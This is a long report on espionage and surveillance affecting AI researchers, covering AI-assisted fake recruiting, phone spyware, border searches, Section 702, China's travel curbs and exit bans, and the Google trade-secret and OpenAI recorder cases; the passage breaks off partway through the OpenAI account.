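AI has made this sort of deception easier. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how hackers misuse the company's Gemini model and other AI tools. Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI to impersonate recruiters, analyse what they have stolen and spread through networks, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

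Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026) describes one such campaign. Between June 8 and 12, a North Korean group posed as recruiters for an AI company and then for two more fake firms, each with its own web addresses and social media profiles. It approached people working in AI, cybersecurity and blockchain. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) explains that Microsoft inferred the use of AI from the speed and breadth of the activity, and that people still direct the operations. The FBI has blamed the same group for very large cryptocurrency thefts, so the group may have wanted money more than research. North Koreans also apply for jobs under false identities.

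Bad grammar and vague flattery used to give away many fake recruiting messages, but targets can no longer rely on those signs. It is safer to look up the recruiter's company independently and call it. A request to open a file or sign in somewhere before the first conversation is a good reason to stop.

### Phone spyware

Spyware on a phone can read encrypted messages because it can capture them as they appear on the screen. It can also turn on the microphone and report the phone's location. Several companies sell such tools to governments. The best-known tool is Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. The most advanced versions infect a phone without the owner tapping on anything.

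Simón Barquera, a nutrition scientist at Mexico's National Institute of Public Health, received alarming text messages in the summer of 2016. One said that his daughter had been in a serious accident. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the links in the messages to NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus. Barquera supported a tax on sugary drinks and had no industrial secrets. Two other campaigners for the tax got similar messages. Mexican agencies had bought Pegasus, but the president at the time denied that his government used it against critics.

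In 2022 Citizen Lab reported that spyware from another Israeli company, Candiru, had been used to target Catalan software developers who worked on digital voting. It found circumstantial evidence pointing to the Spanish authorities. Spain's intelligence service later told a parliamentary committee that it had a judge's approval to watch 18 people connected with the independence movement, and had done so. Citizen Lab had counted at least 65 people targeted or infected, so official admissions cover only part of the case.

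In 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky found spyware on its employees' iPhones, installed by an invisible message. Russia's security service, the FSB, blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA) and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied. Kaspersky published a detailed technical analysis of the infections but named no culprit, so the claim that the NSA was responsible rests on the FSB's word.

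People who build hacking tools can also be targets. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Apple had warned one such developer, who had recently left a Western defence contractor, that someone had targeted his iPhone with government spyware. A first examination of the phone found no infection, but the warning could still have been correct, because good spyware leaves few traces and an attempt can fail.

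A warning from Apple or Google is often the only sign of an attack that a target sees. Genuine Apple warnings also appear when the user signs in to their Apple account, and they never ask the user to click a link or install an app. Lockdown Mode, an iPhone setting, turns off some features that spyware has exploited. It makes the phone less convenient but is worth using for anyone who has had a warning.

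### Searches of devices at borders

Border officers can examine a device openly, and in many countries they need far less justification than police do inland. Sidd Bikkannavar, an American-born engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, landed in Houston from Chile in January 2017. Officers told him to unlock his phone, which belonged to the laboratory. He explained that he had to protect its contents, but he eventually gave them the code, and they took the phone away for about half an hour. Bikkannavar and ten other travellers sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that officers at the border need no suspicion to look through a phone by hand, and no warrant to copy and analyse its contents.

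US Customs and Border Protection processed more than 420 million travellers in fiscal 2024 and searched about 47,000 devices, nine in ten of them manually. The average traveller is therefore very unlikely to have a device searched. But officers do not choose people at random, so the risk to a scientist from a country of concern may be much higher, and the published totals don't show it.

In March 2025 American officers searched the devices of a French space researcher on his way to a conference near Houston, then turned him back. France's research minister said the officers had found messages critical of the Trump administration's science policy. The Department of Homeland Security called that false and said the researcher had taken confidential information from Los Alamos National Laboratory in breach of an agreement. Neither government published the material, so outsiders cannot tell which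 account is right.

In China, rules that took effect in July 2024 let state security officers inspect electronic devices, on the spot in urgent cases. The MSS said this would not mean routine searches of ordinary visitors. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier practice in Xinjiang, where in 2019 a group of newspapers found that border officers were installing an app that copied contacts and text messages from travellers' phones. The app was not aimed at scientists in particular. Intelligence services can also search devices after travellers have entered the country, as the MSS did in the hotel rooms of visiting aviation experts targeted by its officer Xu Yanjun.

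The best protection is to have nothing on the device. Many companies and universities lend travelling staff a nearly empty laptop and phone, and wipe both on return. Someone whose device has been out of sight should tell their employer before connecting it to anything at work.

### Section 702

American agencies can often read a foreign researcher's email without hacking anything, because so many people use American internet services. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government require US communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls and messages of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. A special court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules once a year, but not the individual targets. Agencies can target any such foreigner if they expect the surveillance to produce intelligence in an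 approved category, even if the person is not a spy or a criminal. The agencies had about 292,000 targets in 2024, according to official figures.

The government may not use Section 702 to target Americans, or anyone inside the United States. To target a Chinese engineer in San Francisco, it normally needs an individual court order based on evidence that the engineer acts for a foreign power. If the engineer visits China, the government can use Section 702 to target them there, unless they are a US permanent resident, whom the law treats like a citizen.

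The NSA collects messages that Americans send to its targets. Suppose it targets a professor in Beijing who studies military uses of AI. It can collect her emails with a co-author in Boston, although it could not have targeted the co-author. FBI agents may later search the stored data for the co-author's name. By the government's count, the FBI made about 5,500 searches for Americans in the year to November 2024, down from about 57,000 the year before.

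The main dispute about the law is whether agents should need a warrant for those searches. Goitein (2026), in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, argues that the law has allowed the government to evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. Officials answer that it would often be impossible to get a warrant early in an investigation, and that agents search for Americans' names partly to find the victims of foreign hackers and spies. If so, the search that exposes the Boston co-author's email might also show that someone is trying to recruit the co-author. In April 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant failed in a 212–212 tie.

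The law lapsed on June 12, 2026. Members of both parties had helped to defeat temporary extensions, according to Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues, and companies must still hand over data, because the court approved a one-year certification in March that remains valid until it expires. In November intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to do so before the new Congress sits. The measure would probably be attached to the annual defence bill. Opponents would rather wait, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless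 Spying*, because the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. If Congress does nothing, the certification should run out in March 2027. American agencies could still intercept foreigners' communications abroad under presidential authority, but they could not compel companies to help.

Other governments have similar or wider powers. Chinese law requires network operators to assist the security services, and no independent court approves each year's rules. Russian operators must install equipment that gives the FSB direct access to communications, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2015 that the safeguards against abuse were inadequate. Rivals can also exploit interception systems. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telecoms companies and copied some information they held because of court-ordered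 surveillance requests.

### The order to collect on foreign AI

In section 4(e) of a 2026 memorandum known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting intelligence on foreign AI technologies. Like the Soviet ministries' lists in the Farewell documents, the order specifies which technology intelligence agencies should learn about. It gives the agencies no new legal powers, but makes them more likely to use their existing powers on foreign AI laboratories and the people who work there.

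American officials have long distinguished their own surveillance from the spying they accuse China of. A 2022 executive order on signals intelligence barred agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give US companies a competitive advantage, though it allowed such collection to protect national security. Under the order, a Chinese company's training methods might go to analysts in Washington but not to OpenAI. It is hard for outsiders to check whether agencies observe this distinction, and it makes little difference to a researcher whose email the NSA has read. In AI, the same documents could also bear on both military power and commercial success.

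### American operations against Chinese technology organisations

The best-documented American operation is Shotgiant, which the NSA ran against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel described it in March 2014, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The NSA got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and copied product source code, internal training documents for engineers, and email, including messages of the founder, Ren Zhengfei.

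The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to learn how to spy through Huawei equipment in other countries. "Many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products," according to one document. The published files did not settle the question about the military. The White House said the United States did not pass such intelligence to American companies. Nobody has shown otherwise in this case, but the NSA took much the same material that American prosecutors call trade secrets when someone takes it from an American firm.

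Snowden also told the South China Morning Post in 2013 that the NSA had hacked Tsinghua University in Beijing, including at least 63 computers and servers on one day that January. Tsinghua houses one of China's main research networks, so the agency may have wanted that network's traffic more than the work of the university's scientists.

### China's accusations and the evidence for them

China now publishes accusations of its own. In September 2022, its national computer virus centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and military research. They listed 41 hacking tools, some of which matched tools from earlier NSA leaks, and said the hackers worked US East Coast office hours and took American public holidays off. This evidence is much like Proofpoint's evidence on TA419 and has similar weaknesses.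 Anyone could reuse the NSA tools that leaked in 2016 and 2017, and a careful impostor could work American hours.

In December 2024 China's national cyber emergency centre said that a US intelligence agency was suspected of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese organisations, one that designs advanced materials and one that works on smart energy. In later reports it gave internet addresses and times, and described how the attackers had put malware on more than 270 computers at the materials organisation. The centre did not name the victims, which makes the claim harder to check. The following April, police in Harbin named three people as NSA operatives and said they had taken part in attacks on Huawei, but offered little public evidence.

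In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of hacking the phones of employees at the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. It said that from March 2022 the NSA had exploited a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign phone brand to take over the phones. The hackers allegedly stole login details from the phones and used them to enter the centre's computers. China's cyber emergency centre published a technical account. The US embassy neither confirmed nor denied the operation, and accused China of hacking.

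## How China monitors and restricts its own AI researchers

China guards its AI technology partly by controlling the people who understand it. Officials have advised leading researchers not to visit the United States, made some of them ask permission for any foreign trip, and reportedly stopped two company founders from leaving the country. Many states restrict people who hold official secrets, but China also restricts staff at private companies, some of whom may never have seen a classified document. The laws behind these controls are public, but most of what outsiders know about their use on AI researchers comes from anonymous sources.

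### Travel advice and reports on foreign contacts

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). The authorities also discouraged executives from visiting American allies unless the trip was essential. Officials feared that travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, and that the United States might have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. The Journal cited the case of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request.

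Executives who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. The authorities can use these debriefings to spot foreigners who took an unusual interest in the traveller. They can also find out what the traveller learned abroad, so the debriefings may serve to collect intelligence as well as protect it. Americans with security clearances must also report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, but they accept that duty in exchange for access to classified information.

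GZERO Media (2025) described warnings from officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai, but no formal ban. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and the Chinese government did not immediately respond to Reuters. As examples, the newspaper cited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, who declined an invitation to a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another start-up, who cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Liang's absence is weak evidence, because founders turn down invitations for many reasons.

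### Passports at DeepSeek

In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited three people familiar with DeepSeek as saying that its executives had restricted foreign travel for some employees who develop its models. Two others said that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company High-Flyer is based, had begun screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. High-Flyer was holding the passports of key research staff, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that summarised the report.

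Some later reports gave the state a larger role than the original report in The Information did. ForkLog's headline, *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*, blames the government, whereas The Information attributed the travel limits to company executives and only the screening of investors to officials. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* points out that nobody had confirmed who ordered the limits or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they covered. An employer that keeps an employee's passport relies on its power over that person's job, and only the state can order border officers to turn the person back, but in either case the employee cannot fly abroad without the passport.

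### Permission to travel

Reports of state involvement became much clearer in 2026. On May 26, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by important AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The agencies had notified founders, researchers and executives, choosing them by their importance to the country and not just by rank or employer. A junior engineer with rare knowledge might therefore be on the list while a vice-president is not. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their trips, but did not necessarily need permission.

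In September officials extended the requirement to some spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Relatives of some AI and semiconductor executives need approval even for a short trip. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, adds that the restriction is not a complete ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. The restriction makes it harder for a whole family to emigrate, and someone who leaves alone has to worry about the relatives who stayed, though officials have not publicly given that as a reason.

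Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in May. Still, Bloomberg described people whom agencies had already notified, which is firmer evidence than a report of a plan. Nobody has published the list, its length or how often officials refuse requests.

### The Manus founders

An exit ban is an official order not to leave a country. The best-known one in the AI industry concerns Manus, a company that began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports that both lived in Singapore.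 Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them they could travel within China but not leave.

The Financial Times broke the story, with three sources for the summons and two for the exit ban (Asia Business Daily, *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*). Meta told Reuters that its purchase of Manus had complied fully with the law. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, did not deny the report but said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin Global, *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban*, 2026).

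China blocked the sale in April, and Manus cancelled it and became independent again in August, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). By October the authorities had lifted the ban on Xiao, and the company had raised more than $500 million, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The report that the ban was lifted supports the original story that it had been imposed.

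None of this amounts to an accusation of espionage, and Beijing routinely bars people who may face an investigation from leaving the country (Fortune, 2026). But the Chinese authorities had objected that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and the exit ban kept two people with that expertise in China while regulators stopped the sale. Other Chinese founders who have moved to Singapore now have a reason to hesitate before accepting an invitation to Beijing.

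### The exit rules of September 2026

New rules on entering and leaving China took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The article sets no maximum length for these bans. People who commit offences abroad that endanger national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Article 6 requires officials to give the reasons for a ban in writing and explain how to challenge it. They need not do so if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

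China's State Council says the regulation protects travellers' lawful rights as well as national sovereignty, security and development interests. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue that it is not intended to tighten restrictions on movement. They read Article 4 as requiring an actual violation, so that officials cannot use it against people solely because of their occupation or employer. They also warn companies that a conversation abroad, or remote access to a computer system, might count as a transfer of controlled technology under the export rules.

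The group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that embassies and provincial governments judge what a citizen has done abroad. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which sees the rules as a sign of "just how serious China is" about stopping the transfer of technical knowledge. Other analysts say the rules mostly formalise existing practice, though they also widen official powers over sensitive travel, according to CNA's *‘No problem at all’* (2026).

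The text of Article 4 doesn't explain the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported. They began months before the rules took effect, apply to people who haven't been accused of a violation, and in some cases cover relatives, whom Article 4 does not mention. They may rest on older laws, or on official requests that few companies in China would refuse.

### State-secrets and counter-espionage law

The older laws give officials more discretion. Under the 2012 law on exit and entry, central government departments can stop citizens who may endanger national security from leaving China. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in April 2023, gives the MSS a similar power over citizens who might do serious harm once abroad. Neither law requires a past offence, so Song and Guan's reassurance about the new regulation is of limited use to a researcher whom the MSS regards as a risk.

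The 2023 revision also widened the definition of espionage, which had centred on state secrets and intelligence, to cover other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests". The law does not define that phrase, and a private company's training methods might fall within it. There is no well-documented public case of China prosecuting an AI researcher at a private company on that basis, so it is unclear how broadly officials would apply the definition.

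Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, people in classified posts need approval to go abroad, and for a period after leaving the post they may not freely travel or change jobs. A revision that took effect in May 2024 also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not classified but could do some harm if leaked.

Researchers can find it hard to tell what is secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China, bought a database of Chinese oil wells for a US consultancy. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison for obtaining state secrets. His defenders said the authorities had classified the database only after he bought it. The case predates the current laws, but an AI researcher who discusses unpublished work with a colleague abroad would face the same uncertainty.

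### The MSS's public warnings

The MSS was long one of the more secretive intelligence services. In the summer of 2023 it opened an account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and called on all of society to help catch spies. It has since regularly published warnings, comics and case histories, many about engineers, students and scientists.

One of the first cases concerned a man surnamed Zeng, who worked for a Chinese military-industrial group and had gone to Italy to study. The MSS said a CIA officer at the American embassy in Rome, who called himself Seth, befriended Zeng over dinners, outings and trips to the opera, then asked him for information about the Chinese military and offered him money and help moving his family to the United States. In September 2024 the ministry warned students with access to sensitive research that foreign agents pose as scholars or consultants, offer well-paid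 part-time work or feign romantic interest. In March 2025 it announced that a former assistant engineer at a research institute, surnamed Liu, had been sentenced to death for selling secrets to foreign spies.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The posts usually give only a surname, and Chinese courts hear cases about state secrets in private. Zeng's story matches the recruitment cycle that James Olson described to an American jury, which makes it plausible, but anyone inventing a case would follow the same pattern. In Xu Yanjun's trial, by contrast, defence lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses, and an appeals court published its reasons. The evidence can stay secret even when China fully names the defendant. A court in Suzhou announced a life sentence for John Leung, an American citizen, in 2023, and the MSS later described his alleged decades of work for American intelligence.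 He went home in the 2024 prisoner exchange without the evidence becoming public.

Like MI5 and American agencies, the ministry advises researchers to distrust generous fees for easy work, find out who is really paying, and report an approach early. The main difference is that Chinese citizens have a legal duty to report espionage they discover. The MSS runs a hotline and offers rewards that can exceed 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. An American engineer without a clearance who ignores a suspicious message has usually broken no law. China also promises leniency to people whom foreign services trick or pressure into helping while abroad, if they come forward promptly. The ministry drew that lesson from the case of the researcher Zhang, which it publicised in June 2026.

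### The CIA's videos in Mandarin

The CIA openly invites Chinese citizens to contact it. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin, Persian and Korean on how to do so safely, for example by using an encrypted connection and avoiding a work computer. In May 2025 it released two short films in Mandarin. One shows a senior Communist Party official who fears the next purge, and the other shows a junior official who works hard for people who live much better than he does. In February 2026 it released a third, aimed at military officers.

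The films therefore seek volunteers, and they appeal to fear and resentment more than to money. None of the three has a scientist as its main character, though a disillusioned engineer could follow the same instructions. A CIA official told Reuters in 2025 that the agency would not make more videos if they weren't working, but nobody outside the agency can verify that they work. The films appeared on sites that China blocks, so viewers there must get around censorship to watch them. Volunteers also risk being killed. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

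China's foreign ministry called the 2025 films a political provocation and promised to take whatever measures were necessary against foreign infiltration. Chinese officials present their warnings and controls as a defence against this kind of recruitment, and the films help them make that case. But the films are unlikely to have caused the limits on AI researchers. The Journal reported the travel advice two months before the first film came out, and its sources mentioned leaks and detention, not the CIA's advertising.

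### Gains and costs

Travel limits address a real danger. The MSS has itself copied visitors' laptops, so it knows what a foreign service can do to a traveller. A researcher who stays in Hangzhou is harder for a CIA officer to meet and cannot take a job in California. The limits can therefore protect what DeepSeek's employees know but the company has not published. They do not stop the NSA from intercepting email, and DeepSeek publishes its model weights and technical papers anyway. No public figures show how many leaks the limits have prevented, and such figures would be hard to produce.

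The available data on departures mostly predate the 2026 controls. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 were still working in the United States. Researchers who leave are hard to get back. But many of China's best engineers now never leave. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek built its team largely at home before there were any reports that it was holding passports, which suggests that good jobs in China can keep people there without compulsion.

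The restrictions harm collaboration first. Researchers who need approval for each trip may miss conferences, where they would hear about failed experiments and unfinished work that never get published. American visa restrictions also reduce this contact by keeping Chinese researchers away. Bloomberg pointed to the risk that ambitious engineers will go abroad earlier in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict, in which case China would lose some of the people the policy was meant to keep.

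Travel restrictions also make returning to China less attractive to researchers abroad. American investigations of scientists of Chinese origin have given some of them a reason to return, and in October 2025 China introduced the K visa to attract young foreign scientists and engineers. But a researcher in California who accepts a senior post in Beijing might now need the government's permission for every later trip abroad, and so might their spouse and children.

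## Three cases in the AI industry and what has been proved

American companies cannot hold their engineers' passports, so they depend on noticing a theft and on courts to punish it. The recent cases of Linwei Ding at Google, Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI and Jensen Huang at the chipmaker Nvidia have dominated discussion of espionage in the AI industry. American officials have linked all three to foreign governments, publicly or through the press. By early December 2026, no court had found that a foreign government was behind any of them.

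### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, which gave him access to confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal cloud account from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. He first passed the text through another program, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection.

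At trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The more common figure of 2,000 pages appears to cover only the pages that contained trade secrets. Those pages described the chips that Google designs for AI, the machines that hold them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding did not take model weights, so a rival with these documents would still have had to build the computers and train a model.

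In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a young Beijing company called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China from late October and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to make software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme for start-ups, accepted Zhisuan, and an affiliate took a 7% stake. In November Ding, who had not told Google about either company, circulated a company document about Google's computing platform that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

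Google first questioned Linwei Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. On December 8 he told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

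Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It suspended his network access, searched its logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security staff also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. FBI agents searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

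### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of documents. Both are crimes under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| What the defendant took | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret |
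| What the defendant did | Knowingly stole, copied, sent, received or possessed it without permission | The same |
| Who was to benefit | Anyone except the owner, economically | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew it would happen | Not required |
| Request or support from a foreign state | Not required | Not required |
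| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |

Information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and it has value because others do not know it. A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs. A state university might qualify, but a private company doesn't just because it is in China. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* traces the outcome of Ding's case to that distinction.

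Ding's lawyers argued before the trial that he could not have committed economic espionage because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in 2025, writing that the law does not require government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. But Chhabria already found it "dubious" that Ding had wanted to help China "as opposed to benefiting himself", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024). He left that question to a jury.

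### The verdict and the partial acquittal

The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had protected them badly. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, and Google labelled confidential material inconsistently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. Prosecutors answered that Google logged file transfers, restricted access to sensitive information and trained its staff to protect it.

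Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo also told the jury that Ding "never used" the files, "never transferred them" and "never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Even if that was true, it was not a complete defence, because both crimes depend on what a thief intends or knows when taking a secret, and neither requires the thief to use it.

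On January 29 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", which is more than the charge required prosecutors to prove.

Ding asked Judge Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. Chhabria refused on June 29 but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). A judge can overturn a guilty verdict for lack of evidence only if no rational jury could have reached it.

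The prosecution said Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. An intention formed after the theft could not make it economic espionage. The evidence included his application to a Shanghai talent plan, in which he promised to help China match international levels of computing power, and plans to work with two state-controlled organisations on a supercomputer and custom chips.

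Prosecutors answered that Ding might have planned to work with the state from the start, and that the jury could infer this from what he did later. Chhabria called that a "real stretch". Prosecutors also argued that the crime had continued until December 2023, when Ding downloaded the same files from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he was seeking state customers. But Chhabria said the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. The indictment also gave April 17, 2023, as the end date for every count.

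On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give that government trade secrets. Chhabria wrote that the evidence from late 2023 "merely suggested" that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

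That last point is debatable. A government that buys a better supercomputer benefits from it even if the seller cares only about the money. The statute also covers a thief who merely knows that a government will benefit. If prosecutors had charged the December download as a separate theft, a jury might have had to decide whether Ding knew that a government would benefit. The timing problem is harder to answer because it does not depend on what counts as a benefit.

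The ruling overturned what the FBI had called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. As a result, the best-known court case about theft from an AI company no longer provides evidence that the Chinese government was involved, though the government may still have wanted Google's designs.

In a case with some similarities, the Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE turbine engineer, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. (He is not the David Zheng whom the MSS officer Xu Yanjun tried to recruit.) Prosecutors alleged that Zheng's Chinese companies received government support and made research agreements with state institutions. Because a conspiracy can last for years, charging one may make it easier for prosecutors to connect a defendant's dealings with a state to the theft.

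### Ding's sentence, his appeal and the sanctions

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Xu, by comparison, got 20 years for attempts and conspiracies that never obtained GE's trade secrets.

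Ding could have received ten years in prison for each theft count. Chhabria had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that a theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. A state-backed operation would normally involve more planning, though intelligence services also employ amateurs.

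Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal.

On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. It used a law that took effect in January 2023 and allows sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. State Department spokesman Tommy Pigott called such theft a serious threat to national security, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The official listing for one of the partnerships, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes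 its property and bans almost all transactions with it. Americans also may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing strongly objected.

The sanctions add little to the evidence, because the government can impose them without proving anything to a jury. The indictment charged only Ding. MiraclePlus invested in a company whose founder boasted of his experience with Google's systems, but no court has considered whether MiraclePlus knew about the stolen files. The theft convictions stand unless Ding wins his appeal. It is still unclear whether anyone else in China received the documents.

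### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about September 28. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

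Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no permission to use it. That alone would prove little, since many employees walk past meeting rooms. The footage from October 5, after the discovery, is more damaging because prosecutors say it shows him entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, he allegedly left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder, according to *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), an account of the complaint by the AI news site Bot Mutiny.

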